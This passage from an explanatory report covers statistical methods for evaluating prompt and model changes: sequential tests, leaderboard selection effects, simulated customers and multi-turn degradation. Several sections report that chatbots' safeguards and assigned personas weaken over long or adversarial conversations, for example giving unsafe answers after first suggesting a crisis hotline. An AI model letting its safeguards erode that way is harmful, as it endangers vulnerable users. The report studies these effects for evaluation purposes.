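The test works like a series of bets. The team starts with a wealth of 1 and runs both versions on one item after another, ignoring items where both get the same result. On each remaining item, the team bets half its wealth that the candidate will win. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the wealth reaches 20, the team accepts the candidate. If the items run out first, the team keeps the old version.

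When the candidate is no better than the baseline, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore stop at any point without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%.

The size of the bet matters a great deal when the gain is small. If the shop's 34 wins and 22 losses are spread evenly through the test, they reduce the wealth to about 0.23. When the test bets half its wealth each time, a candidate has to win more than 63% of the differing items for the wealth to keep growing, and the shop's new prompt won 61%. If 61% is its true rate, the test would accept it only a little over half the time, even with unlimited items. Betting about a fifth of the wealth would give an 80% chance of accepting it within about 1,400 items. A one-sided test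 with a fixed number of items needs about 950 for the same chance, but the betting test can often stop early.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models, using 40 items to decide whether to accept changes to a prompt and 120 others to check those decisions. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Accepting every change that scored higher on the 40 items resulted in 3.0 to 3.4 accepted changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them showed no gain on the 120 check items. PACE accepted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. When the available gain was 18 points, PACE achieved 14, while accepting every higher-scoring change achieved all 18.

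In another experiment, the models answered with some randomness and no large improvement was available. Simple acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE averaged less than one change per run. A fixed-size paired test did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit came from requiring evidence at all. Having only forty items also makes false acceptances rare, because the wealth can't reach 20 without at least eight wins, a fifth of the items.

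The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so 100 useless candidates could still produce about five false acceptances. It also relies on the candidate's author having learned nothing from the items used to test it. ZayxShawn reused the same 40 items throughout and treats the effect of that reuse as something to test by experiment. The stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried did not lead to better prompts over whole runs.

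### The score of a version and the value of a procedure

Zhang and colleagues developed SIREN to report results after a search has ended. They define the value of a whole tuning procedure as follows:

θ(B) = expected score on a new item of the version returned by a search with budget B

θ(B) is an average over the searches a team might have run with different development items and random choices. If the shop plans to rerun the same search every month, θ(B) is the better guide to the scores it will get, but if it releases one prompt and keeps it, it needs that prompt's own score.

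SIREN first freezes a shortlist of versions from the search and scores them on a separate pool of items. It then splits the pool in half at random ten times. Each time, it uses one half to set each version's weight and the other to measure the weighted average score. SIREN's estimate is the average of these scores over the ten splits.

To calculate a confidence interval, the method works out how much each item affected the estimate, both by changing the weights and by contributing to the final scores. It then multiplies these effects by random numbers, repeats this 2,000 times with new numbers, and measures how much the estimate varies. This form of bootstrap requires no new searches or model calls. Each item gets the same random number for every system, which preserves the benefit of comparing systems on the same items.

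Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They ran every combination of the two subjects, 11 open models, two search methods and four budgets, 176 in all. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between each of three estimates and a reference value.

| Subject and search method | Best version, chosen and scored on the same items | Best version, chosen on one half and scored on the other | SIREN |
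|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

SIREN's answer to whether tuning beat the default prompt matched the reference in 167 combinations. The answer based on the best version's score on the whole pool matched it in 109. But the reference uses SIREN's weights, which are so nearly equal that a version scoring 5 points higher than another gets only about 5% more weight. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average score, and the best version should exceed it even without luck. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these differences combine estimation errors with differences between the rules.

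The middle column gives a better idea of the winner's curse, because it uses separate items to choose and to score. It is 0.7 to 0.9 points below the first column, so luck probably accounts for less than a point. The choice of estimate can change a team's decision. Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on maths with its default prompt. With one DSPy budget, SIREN put the tuned result at 19.3%, but the best prompt averaged 21.1% when chosen and scored on separate halves. A team that releases its best prompt would learn more from the 21.1% figure.

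Zhang and colleagues use soft weights because choosing a single winner makes the intervals unreliable when versions are nearly tied. In their simulations, coverage of 95% intervals fell to 89.8% with a single winner but stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% with soft weights. The intervals treat the completed search and its shortlist as fixed, so they don't measure how much the results of another search might differ.

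### Splitting by topic and repeating the search

A team has to run several searches to find out how much they differ. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* ran GEPA with three seeds on an agent that searches news articles and writes cited answers. The study had 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and 500 test tasks, and no topic appeared in more than one set. This prevents an optimizer from raising its test score by writing the answers to training questions into the prompt.

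| Seed | Gain on validation tasks | Gain on test tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| Second | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| Third | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

Scores run from 0 to 1. All three test gains were statistically significant, so the method helps this agent. The overstatement was much less consistent across seeds, and a team that had run only the third seed would have thought it small.

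Nearly half of the first seed's winning prompt consisted of training questions and their answers. But the prompt gained only 0.090 on those questions, about the same as on new topics, and 0.112 on new questions about the training topics. Memorised answers therefore explain little of the validation gain, which supports the study's explanation that the overstatement came mainly from choosing among prompts. Ruling out memorisation required both the topic split and these extra tests.

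The shop could split its items by support ticket, so that ten requests written from one ticket all stay in the same set. This requires enough separate tickets, but no extra items.

### Private entries on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks models on a public leaderboard using visitors' votes. Developers could test several variants there and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing Llama 4.

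To see how much this might help, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Many team members worked for Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the difference between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is true, but choosing the best score exploits that noise. With intervals that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. Arena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes arrive. Arena also objected that the much larger gains in a simulation by Singh and colleagues depend on how much the variants are assumed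 to differ. The objection is fair, and the paper's own figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

New votes remove luck from a model's rating, but they don't show whether a model tailored to Arena's voters is better elsewhere. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Private tests can also give developers data for such tailoring. Under an earlier version of LMArena's rules, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, developers received the private rating and data from up to 20% of the votes.

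Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each developer to about three private variants at once. Arena instead said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. Under Arena's policy of April 2026, developers must also confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they will release. These rules address lucky scores and the release of a different model from the one tested, but a developer can still choose the variant that Arena's voters like best.

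### A locked set, a log and regular replacement

The simplest protection is to leave the items for the final comparison unused until development is over. Kaggle did this in the photo competition, where 3,600 items determined the public ranking and another 8,400 determined the final one.

A team whose candidate fails will want to try again. It can judge how far to trust the locked set by logging every use, including the version tested, the result the team saw and the decision it made. The reasoning behind SparseValidate applies if the team learns only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. Dividing the 5% threshold by the planned number of attempts is then enough, even though the team writes each candidate after the last one fails. Before each attempt, the only possible history is that every earlier candidate failed, so the locked items can influence the next candidate only through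 those failures.

With five planned attempts, dividing the usual 5% significance threshold by five gives 1% for each, and detecting a 3-point gain takes about 1,800 items instead of 1,200. If the team also sees the size of each gain, it could respond in many more ways, and this simple correction no longer works.

The table compares what each method requires. Except where it says otherwise, the numbers are for the shop's 3-point gain with 80% power.

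| Method | Items | What the team can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Locked set, used once | 1,200 | The new version beats the old one on similar requests |
| Locked set, up to five pass-or-fail attempts | 1,800 | The same, for the first version that passes |
| A new locked set for each of five attempts | 6,000 | The same, with a separate 5% error rate each time |
| PACE with a suitable bet and new items | Up to 1,400 per candidate | The same, with freedom to stop early |
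| SIREN | About 400 for an interval of ±4.5 points | The expected score of a weighted choice from the shortlist |
| Topic split and three searches | 500 test tasks in the study | The search method finds gains that carry over to new topics |
| Ladder, 100 versions | 280,000 for a 5-point guarantee | The best displayed score is close to the true best |
| Thresholdout, 100 versions | 5.5 million for a 5-point guarantee | Every score it returned is close to the true score |

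A locked set is the most practical choice for a team with hundreds or a few thousand items. Once a version passes, the team can move the locked items to its development set and lock new ones. It then needs to score the current version on the new set, because two sets of 400 requests can easily differ by 3 points in difficulty.

Testing on new items also reveals faults that old items miss. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* points out that an answer written into a prompt is still marked correct on old items after the fact has changed, and recommends testing regularly on a refreshed set.

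Most of the effort in replacing a test set goes into writing and checking the items. ZayxShawn notes that self-modifying agents rarely have a steady supply of new labelled data. The shop receives new tickets every day, but someone has to write a grading rule for each one. At 100 items a week, the shop could replace a set of 1,200 about every three months. If it needed to detect only gains of 5 points or more, about 440 items would be enough, and it could replace the set about once a month.

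## Simulated conversations with many turns

Even a well-protected set of single requests can't test how the shop's new prompt handles a customer who writes back. Conversations are harder to test because the assistant's replies affect what the customer writes next, so two versions can be answering different messages after one exchange. Suppose a customer reports a missing parcel. With the old prompt, the assistant asks for the order number, and the customer sends it. With the new prompt, the assistant finds the order from the customer's email address and offers a refund, and the customer asks how long the refund will take.

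### Replaying recorded conversations

The easiest test reuses the shop's recorded conversations. The team can keep the full history, including the old assistant's replies, and ask each version to write only the next reply. Both versions then receive identical text, so their results can be paired as they are for single requests. Alternatively, the team can send the recorded customer messages one by one and let each version write all its own replies.

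*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, calls tests on fixed conversations static, and tests in which the model's choices affect what it sees later interactive. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) expresses the difference in terms of histories, where a history is everything in the conversation so far. For the reply at a given turn,

replay measures: the new version's average score over histories that the old system produced

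the team wants: the new version's average score over histories that the new version would produce

The two averages are the same on the first turn but can differ on every later one. In the parcel example, the recorded second message is an order number that the new version never asked for. A good assistant will cope, but the team is then testing how it handles an odd message. Using the recorded messages probably favours the old prompt, because the customers were answering questions the assistant asked under that prompt.

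Replay works well for questions about one point in a conversation. If the assistant promised the same refund twice in its twelfth reply, the team can restore the conversation to just before that reply and check whether the assistant repeats the mistake with the new prompt.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) used replay to test whether a model's own earlier replies cause its later errors. In 2,973 finished conversations, they replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last one again. The average score rose by 2.7 points. It rose by 22 points on tasks that required calls to other software but fell by 13 on programming tasks, where the earlier replies probably contained useful work.

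Regenerating a reply can change the result by chance, and a conversation chosen because it went badly will often go better on a second try. To control for this, Li and colleagues also regenerated the last reply in 40 selected conversations with one model, leaving the history unchanged. Replacing the earlier replies still scored 36 points higher. They acknowledge that the result holds only for the recorded user messages. A real person who received "Acknowledged" five times would probably have written something else.

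### Letting a simulated user respond

A simulated user is a language model that plays the customer. It receives a scenario with a goal, some facts and perhaps a personality, and replies to each of the assistant's messages. This avoids the problem of recorded user messages that don't fit the assistant's new replies, but the simulated user's mistakes can affect the test results.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *TurnFlow* that an unconstrained user simulator could drift away from its scenario or reveal facts at the wrong time. They split the simulation into three steps. First, a language model reads the assistant's reply and lists what the reply did and left out. Fixed rules then determine how the simulated user responds, for example by correcting an error or supplying a missing fact. Finally, a language model puts that response into words.

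In one scenario, a beginner wants an Excel sheet to track stock. Over several turns the user adds barcode scanning, live updates across several shops and demand forecasting, then asks for a plan to build it all within a couple of months. The assistant passes only if it rejects the timeline. Each of the nine models tested passed between 43% and 60% of the 490 scenarios. Human reviewers checked 100 scenarios and found that 87 had all three properties they were looking for, so conversation tests also need checking for broken items.

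### Pairing conversations

A scenario replaces the test item. For the shop, it would specify the customer's goal, what the customer knows, the date, the contents of the order database and the rule for judging the outcome. The team restores the same copy of the database before every conversation, because a refund issued in one would otherwise affect the next. The team tests both versions with the same simulator, settings and turn limit.

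The team then runs K conversations per version in each of n scenarios. For each scenario, it subtracts the baseline's pass rate from the candidate's to get a difference D. The gain is the average of D, with a standard error of √(Var(D)/n).

This pairing gives both versions the same situation, but the simulated customer's wording can still differ. The simulator in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) worded the same clue differently in different conversations. Setting the simulator's temperature to zero wouldn't prevent this, because the customer would be responding to different replies from each version. Pairing therefore removes the noise caused by some scenarios being harder than others, but not the randomness of the assistant or the customer.

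That randomness can be large. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) ran two models three times on the same tasks. Agreement between repeated results, measured by kappa, was about 0.46 on chat tasks and at least 0.63 on tasks that used web pages or apps. For repeated pass-or-fail results, kappa equals the intraclass correlation when the pass rate is constant across runs, so about 54% of the variance on chat tasks came from differences between runs of the same task.

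Suppose the shop's conversations behave similarly and each prompt passes about 70% of them. The total variance of one result is 0.21, of which about 0.113 is prediction variance. If the true gain also varies between scenarios, with a variance of 0.02, then

Var(D) = 0.02 + 2 × 0.113 / K

Detecting a 3-point gain with 80% power would take about 2,150 scenarios if each version has one conversation per scenario, or about 570 if each has five. The shop needed about 1,200 single requests to detect the same gain. Repeating conversations is especially worthwhile when scenarios take a long time to write.

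### Why each conversation counts once

A test of 100 conversations with ten graded replies each produces 1,000 grades, but they aren't independent, because an early misunderstanding can spoil every later reply. If grades within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 1,000 grades give about as much information as 270 independent ones.

Counting replies also gives long conversations more weight, and a version's behaviour affects how long its conversations last. Suppose an assistant settles nine customers' requests with two good replies each, then gives a tenth customer twelve bad ones. It has failed one customer in ten, but 40% of its replies are bad. A candidate could also raise its share of good replies by adding a polite message to the end of every chat.

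The team should therefore give each conversation one result, such as whether the customer got the right refund, or first average the reply grades within each conversation. The weighting can matter a good deal. In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced one earlier reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly. The average improvement was 14.8 points when every conversation counted equally and 11.0 when every replacement counted equally. To calculate intervals, they redrew whole conversations at random, keeping each one's results together. A team with several conversations per scenario would redraw whole scenarios instead.

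### One instruction spread over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models perform when they receive an instruction in pieces. They divided each instruction from existing single-message tests into *shards*, which together contain the same information. One maths problem is to work out how long it will take Jay to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The later shards give the number of snowballs he needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt.

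GPT-4o proposed the divisions, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. In each conversation, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It was given all the shards and revealed at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation and rephrasing it. Other calls to GPT-4o-mini detected when the assistant was attempting an answer and extracted the answer for scoring. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or no shards were left. The researchers read several hundred conversations and found that these components made errors in fewer than 5% of them, and that the errors put the assistant at a disadvantage in fewer than 2%.

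The main experiment had three conditions:

- **Full:** the model receives the original instruction in one message.
- **Concat:** the model receives all the shards in one message, as a list. A low score here would mean that dividing the instruction had lost information.
- **Sharded:** the model receives the shards over several turns.

It covered six tasks with 90 to 120 instructions each, and 15 models from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. With ten runs per instruction in each condition, this came to more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000. Averaging the published scores over the models gives:

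| Task | Full | Concat | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Calls to other software | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| School maths | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Captions for tables | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Scores in the concat condition averaged 95% of those in the full condition, so the new wording explains little of the loss. Every model did worse on average in conversation, including the two reasoning models.

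The paper reports the size of the loss in two ways that don't agree. Its abstract gives an average drop of 39%, while its introduction gives a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 points or 28%. The 39% is a relative loss, calculated by dividing each model's sharded score by its full score on each task and averaging the results, which gives about 61%. Plain averages of the same scores are about 66 and 40, a fall of 27 points or 40%, so the published scores support the 39% figure. A single-message score of 90% is typical only of the stronger models on the four tasks with right and wrong answers.

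### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues split the loss into two parts. For the ten scores a model gets on one instruction in one condition,

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

The paper averages aptitude and unreliability over all the instructions. It reports that aptitude fell from about 76 in the full condition to 65 in the sharded one, while unreliability rose from about 24 to 50. The 10th percentile therefore fell from about 53 to 15. Bad conversations worsened much more than good ones, and the paper attributes most of the loss to unreliability.

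This conclusion depends partly on how the measures treat pass-or-fail tasks. With the usual method of calculating percentiles, a model that passes an instruction in two to eight of its ten conversations has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If a model's success rate fell from 100% to 70% on every instruction, nearly all of the loss would appear as unreliability. The measures show that models could often still solve the tasks they failed, but they are much less useful for comparing two versions, because three successes in ten get the same scores as seven.

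Lowering the temperature didn't make GPT-4o reliable in conversation. With the full instruction, its unreliability fell from 17.8 at a temperature of 1 to 2.8 at 0. In conversation, it was still about 30 with both the assistant and the simulated user at 0, probably because a small early difference can change the rest of the conversation.

Reminders helped somewhat. Having the user repeat all the earlier shards in every message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 for the full instruction. A final message restating everything raised it to 76.6, but a real assistant can't predict which message will be the last. The conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), adds that a system prompt warning the model to expect incomplete instructions gained only about 1%.

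The paper links failure to models attempting a full answer too early, filling gaps with assumptions and then relying too much on their earlier wrong answers. On a translation task where each message added two sentences, the two models tested did no worse in conversation. Performance seems to drop only when new information changes the whole answer. This often happens in the shop's conversations. For example, a customer who mentions late on that the parcel was a gift may be entitled to a different refund.

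Real conversations may go better or worse than these simulated ones. Laban and colleagues call their experiment a stress test and believe it underestimates the problem, because their simulated users never give up or misunderstand and always supply everything the task needs. The scoring was also generous, because each conversation received credit for its best answer. But many real users put more into their first message than the simulated users did. In a further experiment with 31 complex instructions, performance dropped sharply even with two shards, so giving slightly more information at a time may not help much.

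### Results with newer models

Newer models lose less accuracy in conversations with many turns, but the loss is still large. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python task.

Li and colleagues ran 627 of these divided instructions on five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16, while the older or smaller models lost 19 to 22. Grok scored highest with full instructions but lost more than Luna, so a better single-message score didn't guarantee a better conversation. GPT-4o lost 19 points in this study and 28 in the original experiment. The newer study used a temperature of zero and scored only the final answer, so differences between the two studies partly reflect their methods.

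Training can remove much of the loss. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training Llama 3.1 8B to hold back its answer until it had enough information raised its sharded accuracy from 44.7% to 71.7%. A change like this would barely show on a test of complete, single-message requests, so a team that used only such a test could reject a valuable improvement.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used questions that real patients had asked in online threads. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Later questions may be harder, a problem the shard experiments avoid by keeping the task the same. Still, the gap between the two models shrank from 17.0 points on the first question to 8.8 on the third, so a gain measured on opening messages can be a poor guide to the gain later in a conversation.

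### Simulated customers with a database

Tau-bench, which Yao and colleagues released in 2024, tests customer-service agents in full conversations. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks, such as changing an order, and 50 airline tasks, such as cancelling a booking. A language model plays the customer from written instructions. The agent has a company policy to follow and tools for reading and changing a database.

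In tau-bench, a conversation passes if the final database exactly matches the expected one and the agent's messages contain any information the task requires. This check allows any wording and needs no model judge. The successor, tau2-bench, adds a telecoms domain in which the simulated customer also has tools.

Tau-bench also introduced the measure pass^k. Both the simulated customer's wording and the agent's behaviour change between attempts. Varying the wording is reasonable because real customers describe the same problem differently, but a simulator that stops following its instructions can also make an agent look inconsistent.

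Checking for an exact database match can give a different result from asking the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people play the customers and then answer a survey. The participants judged 71% of the conversations that failed the check successful, and a third of those that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither judgement is always right. A customer can't see a wrong entry in the database, and an agent that correctly refuses a refund passes the check but leaves the customer without one. Survey ratings for efficiency and overall quality were almost the same for passed and failed conversations, so a team that cares about these qualities has to measure them separately.

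### Whether simulated users behave like people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues made the largest direct comparison of human and simulated customers. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 tau-bench tasks, with three conversations per task, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them.

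The simulated customers were easier to serve than people. Of the messages people wrote, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Simulators also tended to give more details at once. In a task about returning an air purifier, the simulator finished in three turns of tidy sentences, while the person took eight, sent just a name and postcode, and wasn't sure which order it was.

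Asking a simulated user to behave more realistically didn't make it more like a person overall. On 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or people did no better than the general models. The agent also succeeded less often with these four models than with people, apparently because the models followed the task instructions badly.

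The human figure is also an imperfect standard. The participants were acting out someone else's problem and could have misread their instructions, which would make an exact database match less likely. The researchers used a language model to filter out poor role-playing, but some of the 14-point gap may still come from mistakes that customers with real orders wouldn't make.

Seshadri and colleagues found that success rates with a simulated user were too low on some tasks and too high on others. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often GPT-4o succeeded in five conversations with the simulator. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then tried four tasks each with the same agent. The simulated success rate averaged 50% by design, and the rate with American participants was 45.2%. But the agent succeeded with 30.8% of these participants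 on the tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and with only 39.0% on the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

Part of this pattern is a selection effect. A task with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks would have passed in further simulated conversations. Scoring the simulator again on fresh conversations would have separated this effect from real differences between simulated users and people.

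The study's finding about dialect doesn't have this problem. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). A simulator that always writes in one style can't reveal a gap like this.

### Whether a different simulator changes the ranking

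A simulator can give the wrong success rates and still identify the better version, provided it raises or lowers both versions' rates by about the same amount. The two studies with human participants can't show whether this usually happens, because each tested only one agent with people and so couldn't check whether agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators.

Studies that swap the simulator give some evidence that models keep their ranking even when their scores change. *Rufus-Air* (2026) tested four models in three tau2-bench domains, with three different models playing the customer. GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.0% on retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 4 was the customer and 80.7% when Sonnet 5 was. Scores were highest with Sonnet 5 as the customer in all twelve combinations of tested model and domain. In telecoms, the four models ranked in the same order whichever model played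 the customer. In retail, Rufus-Air always came first, though by only 0.2 points when Sonnet 5 was the customer.

These results make it essential to test both versions with the same simulator. If the shop tested its old prompt with Sonnet 4 as the customer and its new one with Sonnet 5, it could measure a gain of more than 20 points even if the new prompt made no difference.

*EIBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people's emotions, compared rankings from two simulators with a ranking from human votes. The rank correlations were 0.82 and 0.70, where 1 means the same order. Each simulator gave its own model a higher score, and the correlations exclude those scores. If the shop switches its assistant to the model that simulates its customers, it should add a simulator from another company, as with model judges.

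Training can also overfit an agent to its simulator. In an exploratory experiment in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), two copies of one small model were each trained with a different simulated customer. At an early checkpoint, each copy did better than the other with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. The experiment used only 34 test tasks and one training run per simulator, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. The pattern is still a good reason to test a trained candidate with a simulator not used in its training.

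Most of this evidence concerns different models, which can be far apart in ability. Two versions of one system are usually closer, and the change itself may interact with the simulator's habits. Suppose the shop's new prompt asks fewer questions. It gains 5 points with customers who give all the details at the start and loses 5 points with those who don't. If 90% of simulated customers give the details but only 40% of real ones do, then

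simulated gain = 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = +4 points

real gain = 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 point

To check for such a mismatch, the team can write scenarios in which the customer holds back details, then weight these and the other scenarios by how often each kind occurs in real chats.

General checks of a simulator's quality may miss such problems. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten kinds of fault, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent, and then applied the checks from four earlier studies. No study's checks detected more than six of the faults, and none detected the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' rankings. Zhou and Hsu's team detected all ten with their own checks, but they designed both the faults and the checks, so other faults would be a fairer test.

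They also compared six simulators on 351 real working sessions in which people and agents built things such as web apps and games. The simulator that best reproduced a reference ranking of the agents was not the one that behaved most like the original users. A team therefore can't assume that the most lifelike simulator is the best for choosing between versions.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues still recommend simulators for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons. They suggest comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases, and reporting whether the ranking held. For the shop, 100 human conversations with each prompt would give a standard error of up to about 7 points. That many conversations would be enough to catch a change that performs much worse with real people, but far too few to confirm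 a 3-point gain.

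## Behaviour that changes over long sessions

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. A test that stops after one reply can't detect this.

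The Decoder reports that OpenAI later claimed an updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. The meaning of that figure depends on whether it counts replies or whole conversations. If each reply had an independent 95% chance of being safe, about 36% of 20-reply conversations would contain no unsafe reply. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further updates for risks that emerge over time.

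### How a small error rate adds up

Suppose the shop's baseline has a 1% chance per turn of making its first serious error, such as refunding the wrong order, and the candidate has a 0.8% chance. On a single turn they differ by only 0.2 points. If the error rate h stays constant, the share of conversations still free of error after t turns is

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

After 50 turns, that share is 60.5% for the baseline and 66.9% for the candidate, a gap of 6.4 points.

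Long tests need about as many turns as one-turn tests to detect the difference, even though the gap is wider. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 35,000 one-turn tests of each version, or about 880 conversations of up to 50 turns. If those conversations stop at the first error, they average about 40 turns each, or about 35,000 in total. Long tests also cost more per turn, because the model has to process the whole history before each reply. If all exchanges are equally long, a full 50-turn conversation requires it to process 1,275 exchanges, compared with 50 in 50 one-turn tests. Discounts for recently processed text reduce the extra cost.

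Long tests are useful because the error rate may change during a conversation. If the candidate's rate rose to 1.4% after turn 25, short tests would still favour it, but from turn 38 onwards a smaller share of its conversations than of the baseline's would be free of errors. After 50 turns, 57.5% of the candidate's conversations would be error-free, compared with 60.5% of the baseline's.

### Old instructions and growing histories

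A system prompt sits at the start of the history, and every turn adds text between it and the next reply. *DIAL* (2026), which trains models to follow instructions to a chosen degree, attributes the weakening of an early instruction to the model paying less attention to it as the exchange grows. This differs from the loss that Laban and colleagues measured when instructions arrive in pieces, because here the model has the whole instruction from the start.

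*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,400 conversations of 50 turns. Simulated users asked a fixed series of questions and set rules taken from real chats, such as a limit on the length of every answer. A model judge checked each reply. Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns when the user gave one rule at the start, and by 38% when the user gave three. When the user added the three rules one at a time, accuracy fell by 63%, but that figure overstates the effect of length, because the last reply had to satisfy three rules and the first only one. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single rule.

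When the user replaced the rule every ten turns, accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41. So models can follow a recent instruction well late in a conversation, and much of the decline comes from the instruction's age. Accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start, so the length of the history probably matters too. If the shop's candidate repeats the refund rules every few turns, it might do much better in long chats without improving on single requests.

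A model's own mistakes can also make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning and reports that models worked correctly for longer when they saw only their most recent turns. This remedy suits only tasks that don't depend on older information. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), letting models reason before answering removed self-conditioning.

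### Changes in persona and safety

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and others in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself. Drift also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity over conversations of up to 15 turns and found large shifts away from their usual assistant character in therapy and philosophy conversations, but only slight shifts in coding and writing ones.

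*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) studied seven models in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models gradually lost their assigned characters and returned to their default behaviour, especially when users asked for help with practical tasks. In those conversations, they also became less accurate at following precise instructions. But they refused more unsafe requests, because the characters had initially made them less safe than the default. A single drift score would not show that one behaviour improved while another got worse.

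Other studies found that safety declined. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities. On average, concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, although in some it rose and then fell. The simulated users were told to provoke failures, so part of the rise may reflect their increasing pressure. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that the share of safe replies kept falling in conversations followed to a depth of 101.

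### Memory carried into new conversations

Some assistants save facts about a user and add them to the prompt of the next conversation. A new chat can then start with the effects of many old ones, including any mistakes in what the assistant saved.

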